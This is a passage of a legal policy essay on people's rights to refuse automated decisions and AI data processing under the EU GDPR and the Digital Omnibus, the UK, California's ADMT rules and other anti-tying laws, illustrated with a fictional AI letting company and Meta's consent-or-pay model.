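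EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposed it for similar reasons. The objection is only half right about the wording, because the Commission's text still allowed automated decisions "only where" one of the three conditions applied, which amounts to a ban on the rest. The change in form matters somewhat, since courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly. But the clause that disregarded human alternatives would have weakened people's power to refuse far more than the change in form.

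The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they opposed another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. The Commission's wording on Article 22 contradicted guidelines the EDPB had endorsed in 2018, under which a company cannot ignore a less intrusive method just because it involves people.

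The member states' first compromise text followed on 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of several changes, including those to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

The idea seems to have survived in a weaker form. By 21 May, the recital on Article 22 in the Council of the EU's revised compromise, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), opened with the right not to be subject to automated decisions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also noted this change. But the recital still appeared to state that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written by a supporter of reform, complained that what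 was left of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

A recital is not binding and cannot override an article, but it can still influence how a court interprets a vague word like "necessary". A company defending an automated rejection would quote it. The Court of Justice could reply that its own test, under which it looks for less intrusive alternatives, comes from the article itself. I expect the recital to matter most before a case reaches the Court, when a company's lawyers are deciding whether it needs to keep any staff on the task.

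In June the governments postponed their agreement. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Czech trade association AAVIT, Germany and seven other countries had asked for more time, and more than 30 industry associations had signed an appeal about the package. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's retreat from simplifying GDPR rules a step in entirely the wrong direction.

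Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors again failed to agree on 7 October but reached a common position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position seems to leave the wording of Article 22 unchanged. White's summary covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, and lists no change to the rules on automated decisions. The summary doesn't show whether the recital from May survived.

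By then, critics had moved on to Article 88bis, under which companies could generally treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes the article, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called this "digital expropriation". Legitimate interest comes with a right to object, and the Commission had originally proposed an unconditional one for AI. noyb reads the Council's version as referring only to the ordinary right, which works in specific cases.

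The European Parliament has no position yet. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 from the centre-right EPP group, the largest in Parliament, as weakening privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it begin negotiations with the Council, so the Commission's wording on Article 22 could still return. Until the two agree on a text, the existing article and test apply.

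Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British landlord therefore doesn't have to show that automating a rejection is necessary. The landlord still needs a lawful ground for using the data, and if that ground is its own interests, the applicant can object. But few applicants will know to object before the automated decision is made, and the new safeguards mostly help afterwards.

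### The letting company under the test

The fictional letting company's name for its service, "AI-managed letting", would do little to show that the AI is necessary under EU law. A court would ask what the tenant is paying for, which is a home that the landlord keeps in repair. Each of the agent's five functions then has to pass the necessity test separately.

Reading the tenant's mailbox (c) most clearly fails the necessity test. Applicants can upload payslips and references themselves, which is workable and far less intrusive. The company argues that documents straight from an employer's email are harder to forge, but this makes access useful rather than necessary. Mailboxes also contain messages from doctors and trade unions, and the GDPR has no contract exception for such sensitive data. The company would need explicit consent, and under Article 7(4) a regulator would doubt that consent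 was freely given if it was a condition of getting the flat.

Training on conversations (d) fails the necessity test for the same reason as WhatsApp's service improvement, because the company can let a flat without it. The company would then probably rely on its legitimate interests, which Article 88bis would make easier, and tenants could object without moving out. Making the repairs agent slightly better doesn't sound like a compelling reason to refuse their objections.

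The add-ons (e) are separate services. If a tenant orders broadband, the company may process the data it needs to supply and bill for it. It can't use the tenancy to justify studying tenants' behaviour to sell them insurance, even if the income keeps rents down. The EDPB has rejected the argument that advertising is necessary because it pays for a service. Tenants also have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, so they can refuse this use of their data outright.

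Accepting and rejecting applicants (a) is harder. Article 6(1)(b) covers the data because the applicant has asked the company to consider an application, and the company needs some financial information to do that. Rejecting someone for a home almost certainly has a significant effect, so Article 22 applies too. Hiring an employee to approve the agent's recommendations wouldn't change that unless the employee really considered each case.

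The company would have to argue that it resembles the employer with tens of thousands of applications. Suppose it has 4,000 flats, relets a quarter of them each year and receives 20 applications for each. At ten minutes per application, those 20,000 applications would take about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time employees. A landlord with 4,000 flats can afford two employees, so under the current guidelines the automated decision is probably not necessary. A single cheap flat that attracted 5,000 applicants in a weekend might justify an automated first sift, though not an automated final choice. Under the Commission's wording of November 2025, it would not have mattered that two employees could make the decisions instead.

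For repairs (b), the company clearly needs to process the tenant's name, address and description of the fault. Article 22 would apply only if the agent's decision had a serious effect, such as leaving a family with a newborn baby without heating in January. The company would then have to explain why it could not have a person answer the telephone. The company itself closed the office, and the Court has never considered a case in which a provider removed the alternative and then argued that none existed. A regulator would probably point to other landlords of the same size that still have a telephone line.

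In less serious cases, neither article helps a tenant who just wants to speak to a person about the boiler. The agent reads the same message a clerk would, so for data protection purposes a clerk is not a less intrusive alternative.

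## How did California write, and then replace, an exception for requested services?

The EU's Court of Justice hasn't decided how much an alternative can cost before a company may ignore it. In late 2023, California's privacy regulator tried to answer that question by drafting a detailed test for when a company could deny people an opt-out from an automated decision. About three months later, it published a new draft without the test.

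In November 2020, California voters approved changes to the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), that created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The amended law required the agency to write rules on opting out of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), but it didn't define ADMT or list any exceptions, so the agency had to work out both.

California's first attempt was the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), a text for the agency's board to discuss before any formal proposal. The law firm Covington's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) fairly called the draft's definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) broad, since it covered any software or process that made a decision about a person or helped someone else make one. People could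 opt out when a business used ADMT for an important decision about them, such as one on housing, jobs, loans, insurance or healthcare, unless the business qualified for an exception under § 7030(m).

### The exception clause by clause

A business could qualify for the exception if it needed the ADMT for security, for resisting fraud, for protecting people's physical safety, or for providing a good or service that the consumer had "specifically requested". It had to use the ADMT solely for those purposes. A company whose screening software also trained on the applications would have had difficulty meeting that requirement.

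For a requested service, § 7030(m)(4) added five clauses:

- (A) The business must have no reasonable alternative to the ADMT.
- (B) The agency presumes that a reasonable alternative exists if one "is or has been used" in the same industry, or a similar one, to provide a similar good or service.
- (C) The business can rebut this presumption by showing that an alternative would be futile, that it would give a less valid, reliable and fair result, or that developing it would impose extreme hardship.
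- (D) If nobody in those industries has ever used an alternative, and the business can show futility, a worse result or extreme hardship, then it has no reasonable alternative.
- (E) The business must write down how it meets these conditions and give the explanation to the agency within five business days of a request.

The agency's example of extreme hardship was a firm with $25 million in annual revenue and 20 employees. The firm could deny the opt-out if its only alternative would cost several million dollars or require 50 new employees with specific technical skills. This is much clearer than the European case law, because it makes cost relevant only when it is extreme for that business. But the example is an easy case. The CCPA's revenue threshold was then $25 million, so this was about the smallest firm that the law covered on revenue alone. The example gives a bank with 10,000 employees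 little guidance beyond showing that the bar is high.

Elsewhere in the CCPA regulations, a business that never set up proper procedures for consumers' requests can't claim that a request takes disproportionate effort. The agency wrote no such rule for extreme hardship, so a company that had dismissed its staff could have counted the cost of rehiring them when claiming hardship.

The comparison of results worries me more than the hardship clause. In the agency's example, a business could keep its résumé-screening software if the alternative was more likely to disadvantage protected groups, so it was enough for the alternative to be less fair. Presumably it would also have been enough for the alternative to be less valid. A lender whose model predicted defaults slightly better than its loan officers could then have denied every borrower an opt-out. As software improved, more businesses could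 have denied opt-outs, including to people who knew the software was better and still wanted a person to decide.

### A service that only a machine can provide

The agency's example of futility was a job-matching service that has to screen thousands of résumés within a few hours to recommend people for a job the same day, which it couldn't do without software.

With enough people, a business could review 3,000 résumés by hand in an afternoon. At two minutes each, they would take 100 hours, or four hours for 25 readers. Hiring 25 readers for an afternoon would be unreasonably expensive, but the agency had a separate, stricter clause for cost, which required a business to show extreme hardship. A business could avoid that requirement by calling human review futile.

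The result in this example depends on the word "same-day", just as the description decided the result for "AI-managed letting". If the service is finding somebody a job by this afternoon from a pile of thousands, only a machine can do it. Some employers do need a worker by the afternoon. But a business could make almost any service fast, call the speed part of the service, and then argue that people are too slow to provide it. Lenders could do this with instant loans and landlords with instant approvals.

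The words "specifically requested" might have been a safeguard, because a business would have had to show that the consumer had asked for the speed. But the agency seems to have overlooked that, in the résumé example, the employer needs someone today while the right to opt out belongs to the job seeker, who may be happy to wait.

Clause (B) was better drafted. The words "has been used" would have stopped a practice from counting as necessary merely because every company had adopted it, as can happen under European law. If every landlord in California replaced its letting staff with software, their former staff would still be evidence that an alternative existed. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 took the opposite approach.

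A business might have argued that instant letting isn't "similar" to the older kind, so the presumption didn't apply. The agency's example suggests that this argument would have failed. In that example, a business used the speed of its same-day job service to rebut the presumption, which means that the agency regarded ordinary, slower recruitment as a similar service.

### Does clause (D) fit the others?

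The agency presumes that a landlord, whose industry has always read applications by hand, has an alternative. The landlord can rebut this by showing futility, a worse result or extreme hardship. The agency makes no such presumption about a start-up offering something that nobody has ever provided without software, but under clause (D) the start-up can establish that it has no reasonable alternative by showing any of the same three things. Both businesses therefore seem to have to prove the same thing, in which case the presumption makes no difference.

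One way to make sense of the text is to read (D) as a safe harbour. The start-up could then prove that it has no alternative either through the three grounds or in some other way, while the landlord would have only the three grounds. This reading gives the presumption a purpose but creates a new problem, because (D) covers what follows when the start-up succeeds, and no clause covers what follows when the landlord does. Read literally, the text requires a landlord who has removed the presumption to still satisfy (A), without any guidance on how. The agency can't have meant that, or its résumé example would have been pointless.

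The agency probably wanted the same test for everyone and wrote it twice. An industry's past would still have mattered as evidence, since a business would struggle to show that reading applications without the software was futile if its competitors had done so until the year before. If the agency had wanted the past to count for more, it could have asked for stronger proof from businesses whose industry had once managed without the software.

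### Human appeal takes its place

The next version was the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), from March of that year. The requested-service exception had gone, along with its presumption and its duty to give written reasons. Three other kinds of exception remained or were new:

- Under the human appeal exception, a business could deny the opt-out for any "significant decision" (roughly the important decisions of the first draft) if it let people appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the result.
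- Under the evaluation exception, a business could deny the opt-out in hiring, admissions, the allocation of work and pay, and some monitoring of workers and students. The ADMT had to be necessary for the purpose, and the business had to check that it worked and didn't discriminate.
- The security exception covered ADMT that a business needed for security, fraud prevention or physical safety.

The agency's fact sheet, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations*, explains that the security exception applied only to profiling people at work, in education or in public places. The draft didn't make this clear, and a landlord could easily have read the exception as covering decisions about tenants.

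The agency also narrowed its definition of ADMT. Software that helped a person decide now counted only if its output was a key factor in the decision, such as a score that a manager mainly relied on.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), published in July, defends the evaluation exception by saying that an opt-out may not be feasible in some settings, such as same-day hiring. In 2023, same-day hiring was a hard case that a business had to prove. By 2024, the agency was using it to justify exempting hiring in general, including for jobs that stay open for two months. The ADMT still had to be "necessary" for assessing applicants, but the agency no longer explained how to determine whether it was.

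The July document doesn't discuss the exception that the agency had dropped. The agency most likely dropped it because the option of a human appeal made it pointless. A business that could deny an opt-out by offering an appeal would have little need to prove that it had no reasonable alternative.

The March draft was stricter on one subject than any rule California has now. It required businesses to let people opt out of two uses, with no exceptions: profiling for behavioural advertising, and training ADMT that could make significant decisions, identify people or generate deepfakes. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the formal proposal of 22 November 2024, kept this rule and almost the same exceptions for other uses.

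### What each side asked for

The agency extended its comment deadline to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the agency had invented opt-out rights that weren't in the law, and that the opt-out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, complained that the agency was turning a privacy law into an AI law.

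The complaint about authority is weak for important decisions, since the law expressly requires the agency to write rules on opting out of ADMT. It is stronger against the right to opt out of training, because a company that trains a system hasn't yet decided anything about anyone.

In a comment that the California Privacy Protection Agency published, one business objected to new disclosures for customers who had already agreed to receive its products and services. This common argument, that accepting the terms is enough, assumes that someone who signs up for a service has agreed to any way the business later runs it.

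On the other side, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) that companies could define themselves out of the rules. It pointed to New York City, where employers decide whether the city's law on automated hiring tools applies to them, and only the few that admit they are covered disclose anything. CDT was worried about the November 2024 definition, which still covered software that was a key factor in a person's decision.

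Businesses got most of what they wanted. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency limited automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces a human decision, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. In its replies to comments, the agency confirmed that the notice, opt-out and access rules apply only when businesses use ADMT to make significant decisions. This is very close to what CalChamber requested. The agency also dropped the opt-outs for training and behavioural advertising, and removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions.

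The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives the same reason for most of these changes: to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The agency also wanted to match the laws of other jurisdictions, and said it might revisit the definition. It deleted the word "necessary" from the exceptions for hiring and for allocating work, and said this would help businesses by "making it easier for them to qualify for this exception".

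The agency said it deleted the security exception because it had meant the exception only for kinds of profiling that the rules no longer covered. It added that businesses could protect themselves by offering an appeal, or by denying an opt-out request that they reasonably believed to be fraudulent. Denying fraudulent requests doesn't help much, since someone who submits a forged payslip can still make a genuine request to opt out.

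The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) is dated 22 September and makes them effective from 1 January 2026. But businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT part, so in early December 2026 Californians still can't insist on an opt-out.

### The final list of exceptions

Law firms disagree in their client summaries about which exceptions the final rules contain. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, lists one for ADMT that a business uses only for security, fraud prevention or physical safety, and the National Law Review republished the same text. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes exceptions for human appeal, hiring and admissions, and work and pay.

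Manatt is right. Under § 7221(b) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business can deny the opt-out in three situations:

1. It offers an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the ADMT's output, considers what the person submits and has authority to change the decision.
2. It uses the ADMT solely to assess someone's ability to perform at work or in an educational programme, for hiring or admission, and the ADMT works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.
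3. It uses the ADMT solely to allocate work or set pay, on the same two conditions.

Security and fraud now affect only what a business may leave out when it explains its ADMT, which may be how the mistake arose. A landlord who relied on the wrong summary might deny every applicant an opt-out because the landlord's software looks for forged documents.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* makes a different mistake by stating that businesses must let consumers appeal. A business can choose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and in hiring it may not have to offer either. Someone like Derek Mobley, who blames screening software for more than 100 rejections, could defeat the hiring exception by proving unlawful discrimination. But he would have to show this about software that the employer chose and he had never seen.

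A business that does offer an opt-out must tell people, before using the ADMT, how it will decide about them if they opt out. If they opt out in time, it must not start processing their data with the ADMT, and it must wait at least a year before asking them to change their minds. The CCPA also forbids retaliation. Together, these rules give people a veto over the use of ADMT, but a business can usually avoid offering the opt-out.

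| | December 2023 draft | March and November 2024 texts | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that helps a person decide | Covered | Covered if it is a key factor | Not covered if the person properly reviews the case |
| Exception for a requested service | Yes, if there is no reasonable alternative | No | No |
| Exception for offering a human appeal | No | Yes, for any significant decision | Yes, for any significant decision |
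| Exception for hiring | Only through the general exceptions | Yes, if the ADMT is necessary and the business has evaluated it | Yes, if the ADMT works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate |
| Exception for security and fraud | Yes | Yes, though the agency meant it only for some profiling | No |
| Opt-out from training | An option for the board to discuss | Yes, for some systems, without exceptions | No |

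The end of the requested-service exception had mixed effects for consumers. A business that met the 2023 test had to give people a way to complain, but no alternative to the automated system. Under the final rules, a bank or hospital that denies an opt-out must at least offer an appeal. But in 2023 a business had to show that it couldn't reasonably manage without the system before it could deny an opt-out. Now it doesn't have to show any need for the system, as long as people can appeal to a person. Britain chose much the same arrangement when it replaced Article 22.

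### The letting company in California

Suppose the invented letting company, with its 4,000 flats and 20,000 applications a year, operates in California. The CCPA may not cover it. Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations* explains that the law covers businesses with more than $26.6 million in revenue or large volumes of personal data. If the company owns the flats and charges $2,000 a month for each, it takes in $96 million a year and is covered. If it manages them for an 8% fee, it takes in less than $8 million a year, and its applicants may have no rights under either version.

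If the company owns them and its agent accepts and rejects applicants without human involvement (function (a) in the original example), the applicants could opt out under the 2023 draft unless the company met the test for a requested service.

Applicants had asked for a flat, but the company would start by arguing that they had specifically requested "AI-managed letting", the name used in its terms. Even if the agency accepted this, clause (B) would count against the company, because landlords have always read applications, and this company did so itself until it closed its office. The company would then have to prove one of the three grounds.

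The company's futility argument would fail, because two employees could read every application and only the people who opted out would need a human decision. If one applicant in ten opted out, reading their applications would take about a fifth of one full-time job. On this point, the California draft demanded less of businesses than Article 22, which requires the company to justify automating the decision for everybody.

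A claim of extreme hardship would fail too. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, a fifth of their time costs $16,000, or $4 a flat. The company probably couldn't rely on advertising approval within 60 seconds either. No employee can read an application that fast, but an applicant who opts out has presumably decided that they can wait.

The company's best argument would be that its software is fairer than its letting agents. If it had good evidence that the agents had discriminated more than the software, it could have denied the opt-out and kept using the software. Without such evidence, it would have had to give applicants a human decision on request.

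The final rules are easier on the company. It could give each application to an employee who understands the agent's output, reviews the other relevant information and has authority to disagree. An employee who approved everything in a few seconds wouldn't count. If the employee meets these conditions, the agent would no longer be ADMT, and the company wouldn't have to offer applicants notice, an opt-out or an appeal. This is a respectable way to avoid those requirements, since applicants get real human involvement, but it would take two full-time employees.

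The company could also let flats to whoever pays the deposit first. A decision based solely on vacancy and payment doesn't count as a significant decision, so applicants couldn't refuse to have a machine make it. They would have little reason to refuse, because the machine wouldn't evaluate them.

The company would most probably keep the agent and offer an appeal. It would have to tell applicants about the appeal before collecting their data and carry out a general risk assessment, but it wouldn't have to explain why two employees couldn't do the work. Whether such appeals change many decisions is an empirical question. Timing is also a problem in letting. The regulations generally allow a business 45 days to answer an appeal, and nothing in § 7221 requires the company to keep the flat empty in the meantime, so a rejected applicant could win after somebody else had moved in.

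## Can a law stop companies making a service conditional on consent?

A business in California that offers an opt-out can't retaliate against people who use it. Lawmakers elsewhere have written broader protections, often called anti-tying rules, which forbid companies from refusing service to people who decline processing the service doesn't need. Under such a rule, a weather app can't require access to its users' contacts, because it can forecast rain without them.

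This rule covers only processing that the service doesn't need, so a provider can also escape it by proving that the processing is necessary. Otherwise, the rule seems to protect a tenant who wants the flat without the AI agent.

### What the laws forbid

The best-known rule against this practice is Article 7(4) of the GDPR, which falls short of a ban. When judging whether consent was freely given, regulators and courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. Recital 43 adds a presumption that such consent isn't freely given, which a company can try to rebut. Article 7(4) also matters only when a company relies on consent. From 2018 until late 2023 Facebook relied on other legal grounds, so by its own account the article didn't apply.

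Article 16 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), as translated in Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13–37)*, says a company may not refuse its products or services to people who decline or withdraw consent to the processing of their personal information, unless that processing is necessary to provide the product or service.

Article 16 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act similarly limits companies to collecting the minimum personal information they need. According to Prighter's *Restriction on Collection of Personal Information*, companies bear the burden of proving that they did so. They must also tell people that they can refuse to give more, and according to an older translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, they can't deny goods or services to people who refuse.

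Canada's privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, has a weaker test. Under principle 4.3.3, an organisation can't make a service conditional on consent to more than its "explicitly specified, and legitimate purposes" require. But the organisation specifies those purposes itself, so a landlord that listed "improving our AI agent" among them could argue that it can require tenants to let it train on their messages. The tenants would have to argue that the purpose isn't legitimate.

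California's ban on retaliation, Civil Code § 1798.125, protects people who have used one of their rights under the CCPA, such as the right to opt out of the sale of their data. A business can't respond by denying them goods, charging them more or giving them worse service, unless the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data to the business. The ban doesn't cover a business that makes AI training a condition of service, because the state's privacy agency dropped the opt-out from AI training and so Californians have no such right to use. The rights themselves have exceptions for necessity. For example, a business can refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs to provide a service the person requested.

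Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, largely avoids the problem of forced consent by making consent irrelevant. A business can't collect or use sensitive data, such as health or biometric data, unless doing so is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service that the consumer requested. For ordinary data, it may collect what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. A company gains nothing by pressing people to consent to other uses of their sensitive data, because consent doesn't make those uses lawful. The drawback is that people who want to allow such uses can't. Companies also still have a reason to describe their products so that the AI is part of what the customer requested, as with California's 2023 draft.

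| Rule | What a company may not do | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(4) and recital 43 | Rely on consent that it made a condition of a contract (a presumption, not a ban) | The contract needs the processing |
| China, PIPL Article 16 | Refuse service to someone who declines or withdraws consent | The product or service needs the processing |
| South Korea, Article 16 | Refuse service to someone who won't give more than the minimum | The data belongs to the necessary minimum |
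| Canada, PIPEDA principle 4.3.3 | Make consent a condition of supply | The company's specified and legitimate purposes require the data |
| California, § 1798.125 | Penalise someone for using a privacy right | The difference in price or quality reflects the value of the data |
| Maryland | Collect or use sensitive data, even with consent | It is strictly necessary for a product the person requested |

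### Who decides what a service needs

In 2009 Canada's privacy commissioner accepted that Facebook could make advertising a condition of membership, because the site was free and advertising paid for it. Users could refuse only a more intrusive kind of ad, which used their actions to promote products to their friends. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board rejected a similar argument about personalised advertising on Facebook.

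The two regulators disagreed about whether a service "needs" whatever pays for it. Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, criticises the EDPB's view, arguing that a version of a service can be technically possible but too uneconomic for anyone to offer. That is a fair point about extreme cases, but if a company can count lost income as a need, it can call any profitable condition necessary, and the anti-tying rule then forbids almost nothing.

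Chinese regulators decided what data apps need instead of leaving it to companies. In 2021 they published a list of 39 common types of app, with the basic service of each type and the data required for it. Thirteen types, including browsers and news apps, need no personal data. An app for letting homes needs the user's phone number and basic property details such as the address, size and rent. Under this list, the invented letting company couldn't have made applicants link their mailboxes to use its app. Such a list goes out of date, though, and this one, written for phone apps, has no entry for an AI agent that reads mail, makes bookings and pays bills.

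### An alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee"

Answering a German court in July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that people can consent freely to a company as dominant as Facebook. The judges also said that dominance counts against the company, which has to prove that its users chose freely.

They also said that users must be free to refuse each processing operation that the contract doesn't need without giving up the service. The company must therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing.

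The words about the fee are harder to interpret. Facebook was free at the time and the German court hadn't asked about prices, so the judges didn't explain when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate. "Necessary" could mean that the company would otherwise lose money on people who refuse, or just that it would earn less from them. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads the decision as letting dominant platforms sell a paid version to users who reject the processing.

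Meta read it that way too. In November 2023 it began requiring European users of Facebook and Instagram to consent to personalised advertising, pay €9.99 a month (€12.99 if they subscribed on a phone) for a version without ads, or stop using the service.

### The data protection board's answer

In January 2024 the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators asked the EDPB whether people can give valid consent under this model, which lawyers call "consent or pay". The board replied in April with its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), which concluded that, in most cases, a large platform can't obtain valid consent if it offers users only a choice between paying a fee and accepting behavioural advertising, meaning ads based on a profile of what they do.

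The board was mainly concerned about people who take neither option. A parent may lose the group where other parents plan children's activities, and someone who makes videos may lose an audience built over years. They can't easily move their friends or followers to another platform. The board thought people who stand to lose this much are unlikely to be choosing freely.

The EDPB suggests a third option, with no fee and no behavioural advertising. The platform could still show ads that match the page or topics the user has chosen. The board didn't make this option compulsory, and acknowledged that platforms have no general duty to provide services for free. But a platform without this third option will find it much harder to prove that people consented freely. The board also warned against turning data protection into a paid feature.

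Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024), from the French digital advertising industry, objects that the board was close to interfering with companies' business models by imposing a free option. The board did go further than the CJEU, which mentioned a fee but no third option. But the Court also stressed that people must be able to refuse without detriment, and a fee they can't afford is a detriment.

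The opinion covers only behavioural advertising by large platforms. The board planned broader guidelines, but *Consent*, the EDPB's list of documents on the subject, included none in June 2026. In April 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to the opinion because the opinion doesn't bind the company.

### What the Commission forced Meta to offer

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for a few very large platforms called gatekeepers, gave the European Commission more power than the EDPB had. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent before it combines a person's data across its services or uses data from other companies' sites for its ads. It must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent version.

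In October 2025 the European Commission and EDPB (2025) published draft guidelines on how this law fits with the GDPR. PPC Land's *EU publishes 100 responses on rules that could reshape big tech* explains that gatekeepers can't use contractual necessity or their own interests to justify these uses of data. So Meta can't avoid this rule by saying its service needs the processing. The alternative can be worse than the main version only where the lack of data directly makes it worse. According to the EDPB's *Final Minutes* (2026), the board expected to vote on the final guidelines in late 2026.

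The Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta's model in June 2024, according to the advertising industry publication The Current. In November, Meta added a free option with less personalised ads and cut the subscription price. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, but the fine covered only March to November 2024, as TechRadar's *Meta promises to reduce data sharing for EU users by 2026* notes. PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice* puts the fine at $232 million, about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue.

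The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta had agreed to change its model again. Since January 2026, Meta has asked users whether they want to pay for no ads or use the service free with ads. Those who choose ads can then pick personalised or less personalised ones, so refusing full personalisation no longer costs money.

In *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, accepts that Meta has made some improvements, such as removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the second question. BEUC still objects that the free alternative only appears at that second step, and that Meta probably preselects whatever a user had before, which for most people is full personalisation. Meta also uses ad breaks to interrupt people who choose less personalised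 ads. BEUC has filed complaints against Meta and isn't neutral, but it published screenshots of the new design.

BEUC argues that having less data doesn't oblige Meta to introduce ad breaks. Meta could answer that less personalised ads earn less, so it has to make people look at them for longer. If the Commission wants to enforce the word "equivalent", it will have to decide whether lost income is a "direct consequence" of lost data, the same question that arose in Canada in 2009.

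### Does a fee help people refuse?

The best argument for a fee is that somebody has to pay for the service. If refusal were free, most people might refuse, and a company funded by advertising would have to charge everybody or close. Meta's subscription was also an improvement for people who could afford it, because Facebook offered no ad-free version before November 2023.

The argument against letting companies charge people who refuse consent is that it makes refusal a privilege. €9.99 a month is about €120 a year, so a person who used ten services at that price would pay about €1,200 a year to keep a fundamental right. Many people would have to consent to all ten. The company also sets the price. In the quarter before it launched its €9.99 subscription, Meta reported revenue of about $19 per Facebook user in Europe, or a little over $6 a month, so the fee was well above what the average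 user brought in. People willing to pay may be worth more than average to advertisers, but Meta later cut the price to €5.99, which suggests it didn't need to charge €9.99.

California at least makes a company justify charging people to opt out of the sale of their data. In an example in the CCPA regulations, a music service has a free version and one that costs $5 a month, and only paying customers can opt out. This is unlawful discrimination unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data. A business that can't make a good-faith estimate of that value can't charge the difference.

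A fee seems defensible for a small news site that has few other sources of income and many competitors. It is much harder to defend for a platform that people can't leave. Meta's case is weaker still because it now offers a free version with less personalised advertising, which it could have offered in 2023.

### Would the same model work for AI?

An AI provider could copy Meta by charging people who don't want the AI or don't want it trained on their data.

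Charging people to avoid an AI feature makes little sense when the feature is an extra. Meta loses revenue when someone refuses targeted ads, but Microsoft saves the cost of running Copilot when a subscriber refuses it. So Microsoft's Classic plan, which left out the AI, was cheaper than the plan that included it. A provider would struggle to show that it needs to charge a fee for a version that costs it less to provide.

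The economics change where AI has replaced staff, because the company has to pay someone to handle refusals. In the Californian example, where the letting company's applicants could opt out, an employee who decided one application in ten cost $16,000 a year, or $8 for each of the 2,000 applicants who refused. The company could charge them $8 each and call the fee appropriate, since it only covers the cost. But people often apply for many flats before they get one, and those with the weakest applications would pay most often. In California the company would also have to relate the fee to the value of the applicants' data, which has no obvious connection to the employee's wages.

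People can often already refuse AI training without giving anything up. In April 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT users opt out of training on their new conversations, but those who did lost their saved chat history. About a year later it separated the two settings. Since OpenAI could store a conversation without training on it, the original opt-out didn't offer an equivalent alternative in the EDPB's sense. OpenAI also excludes its business customers' data from training by default, while individual users have to find the setting themselves.

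In Europe, people have been able to refuse AI training without losing the service mainly through the right to object. When Meta began training AI on European adults' public posts in May 2025, it relied on legitimate interests as its legal ground and provided an objection form. People who used the form kept their accounts. In *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, the EDPB warns companies not to choose this ground just because it seems less constraining. Before they start processing data, companies must document their interest, check that no less intrusive method would work as well, and weigh that interest against people's rights.

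If Meta had relied on consent instead, it would have needed every user to agree, and Article 7(4) would have stopped it from requiring that agreement in return for an account. Under legitimate interests, it can train on users' data unless they object, so people who don't find the objection form end up in the training data. Those who do find it are about equally well off either way.

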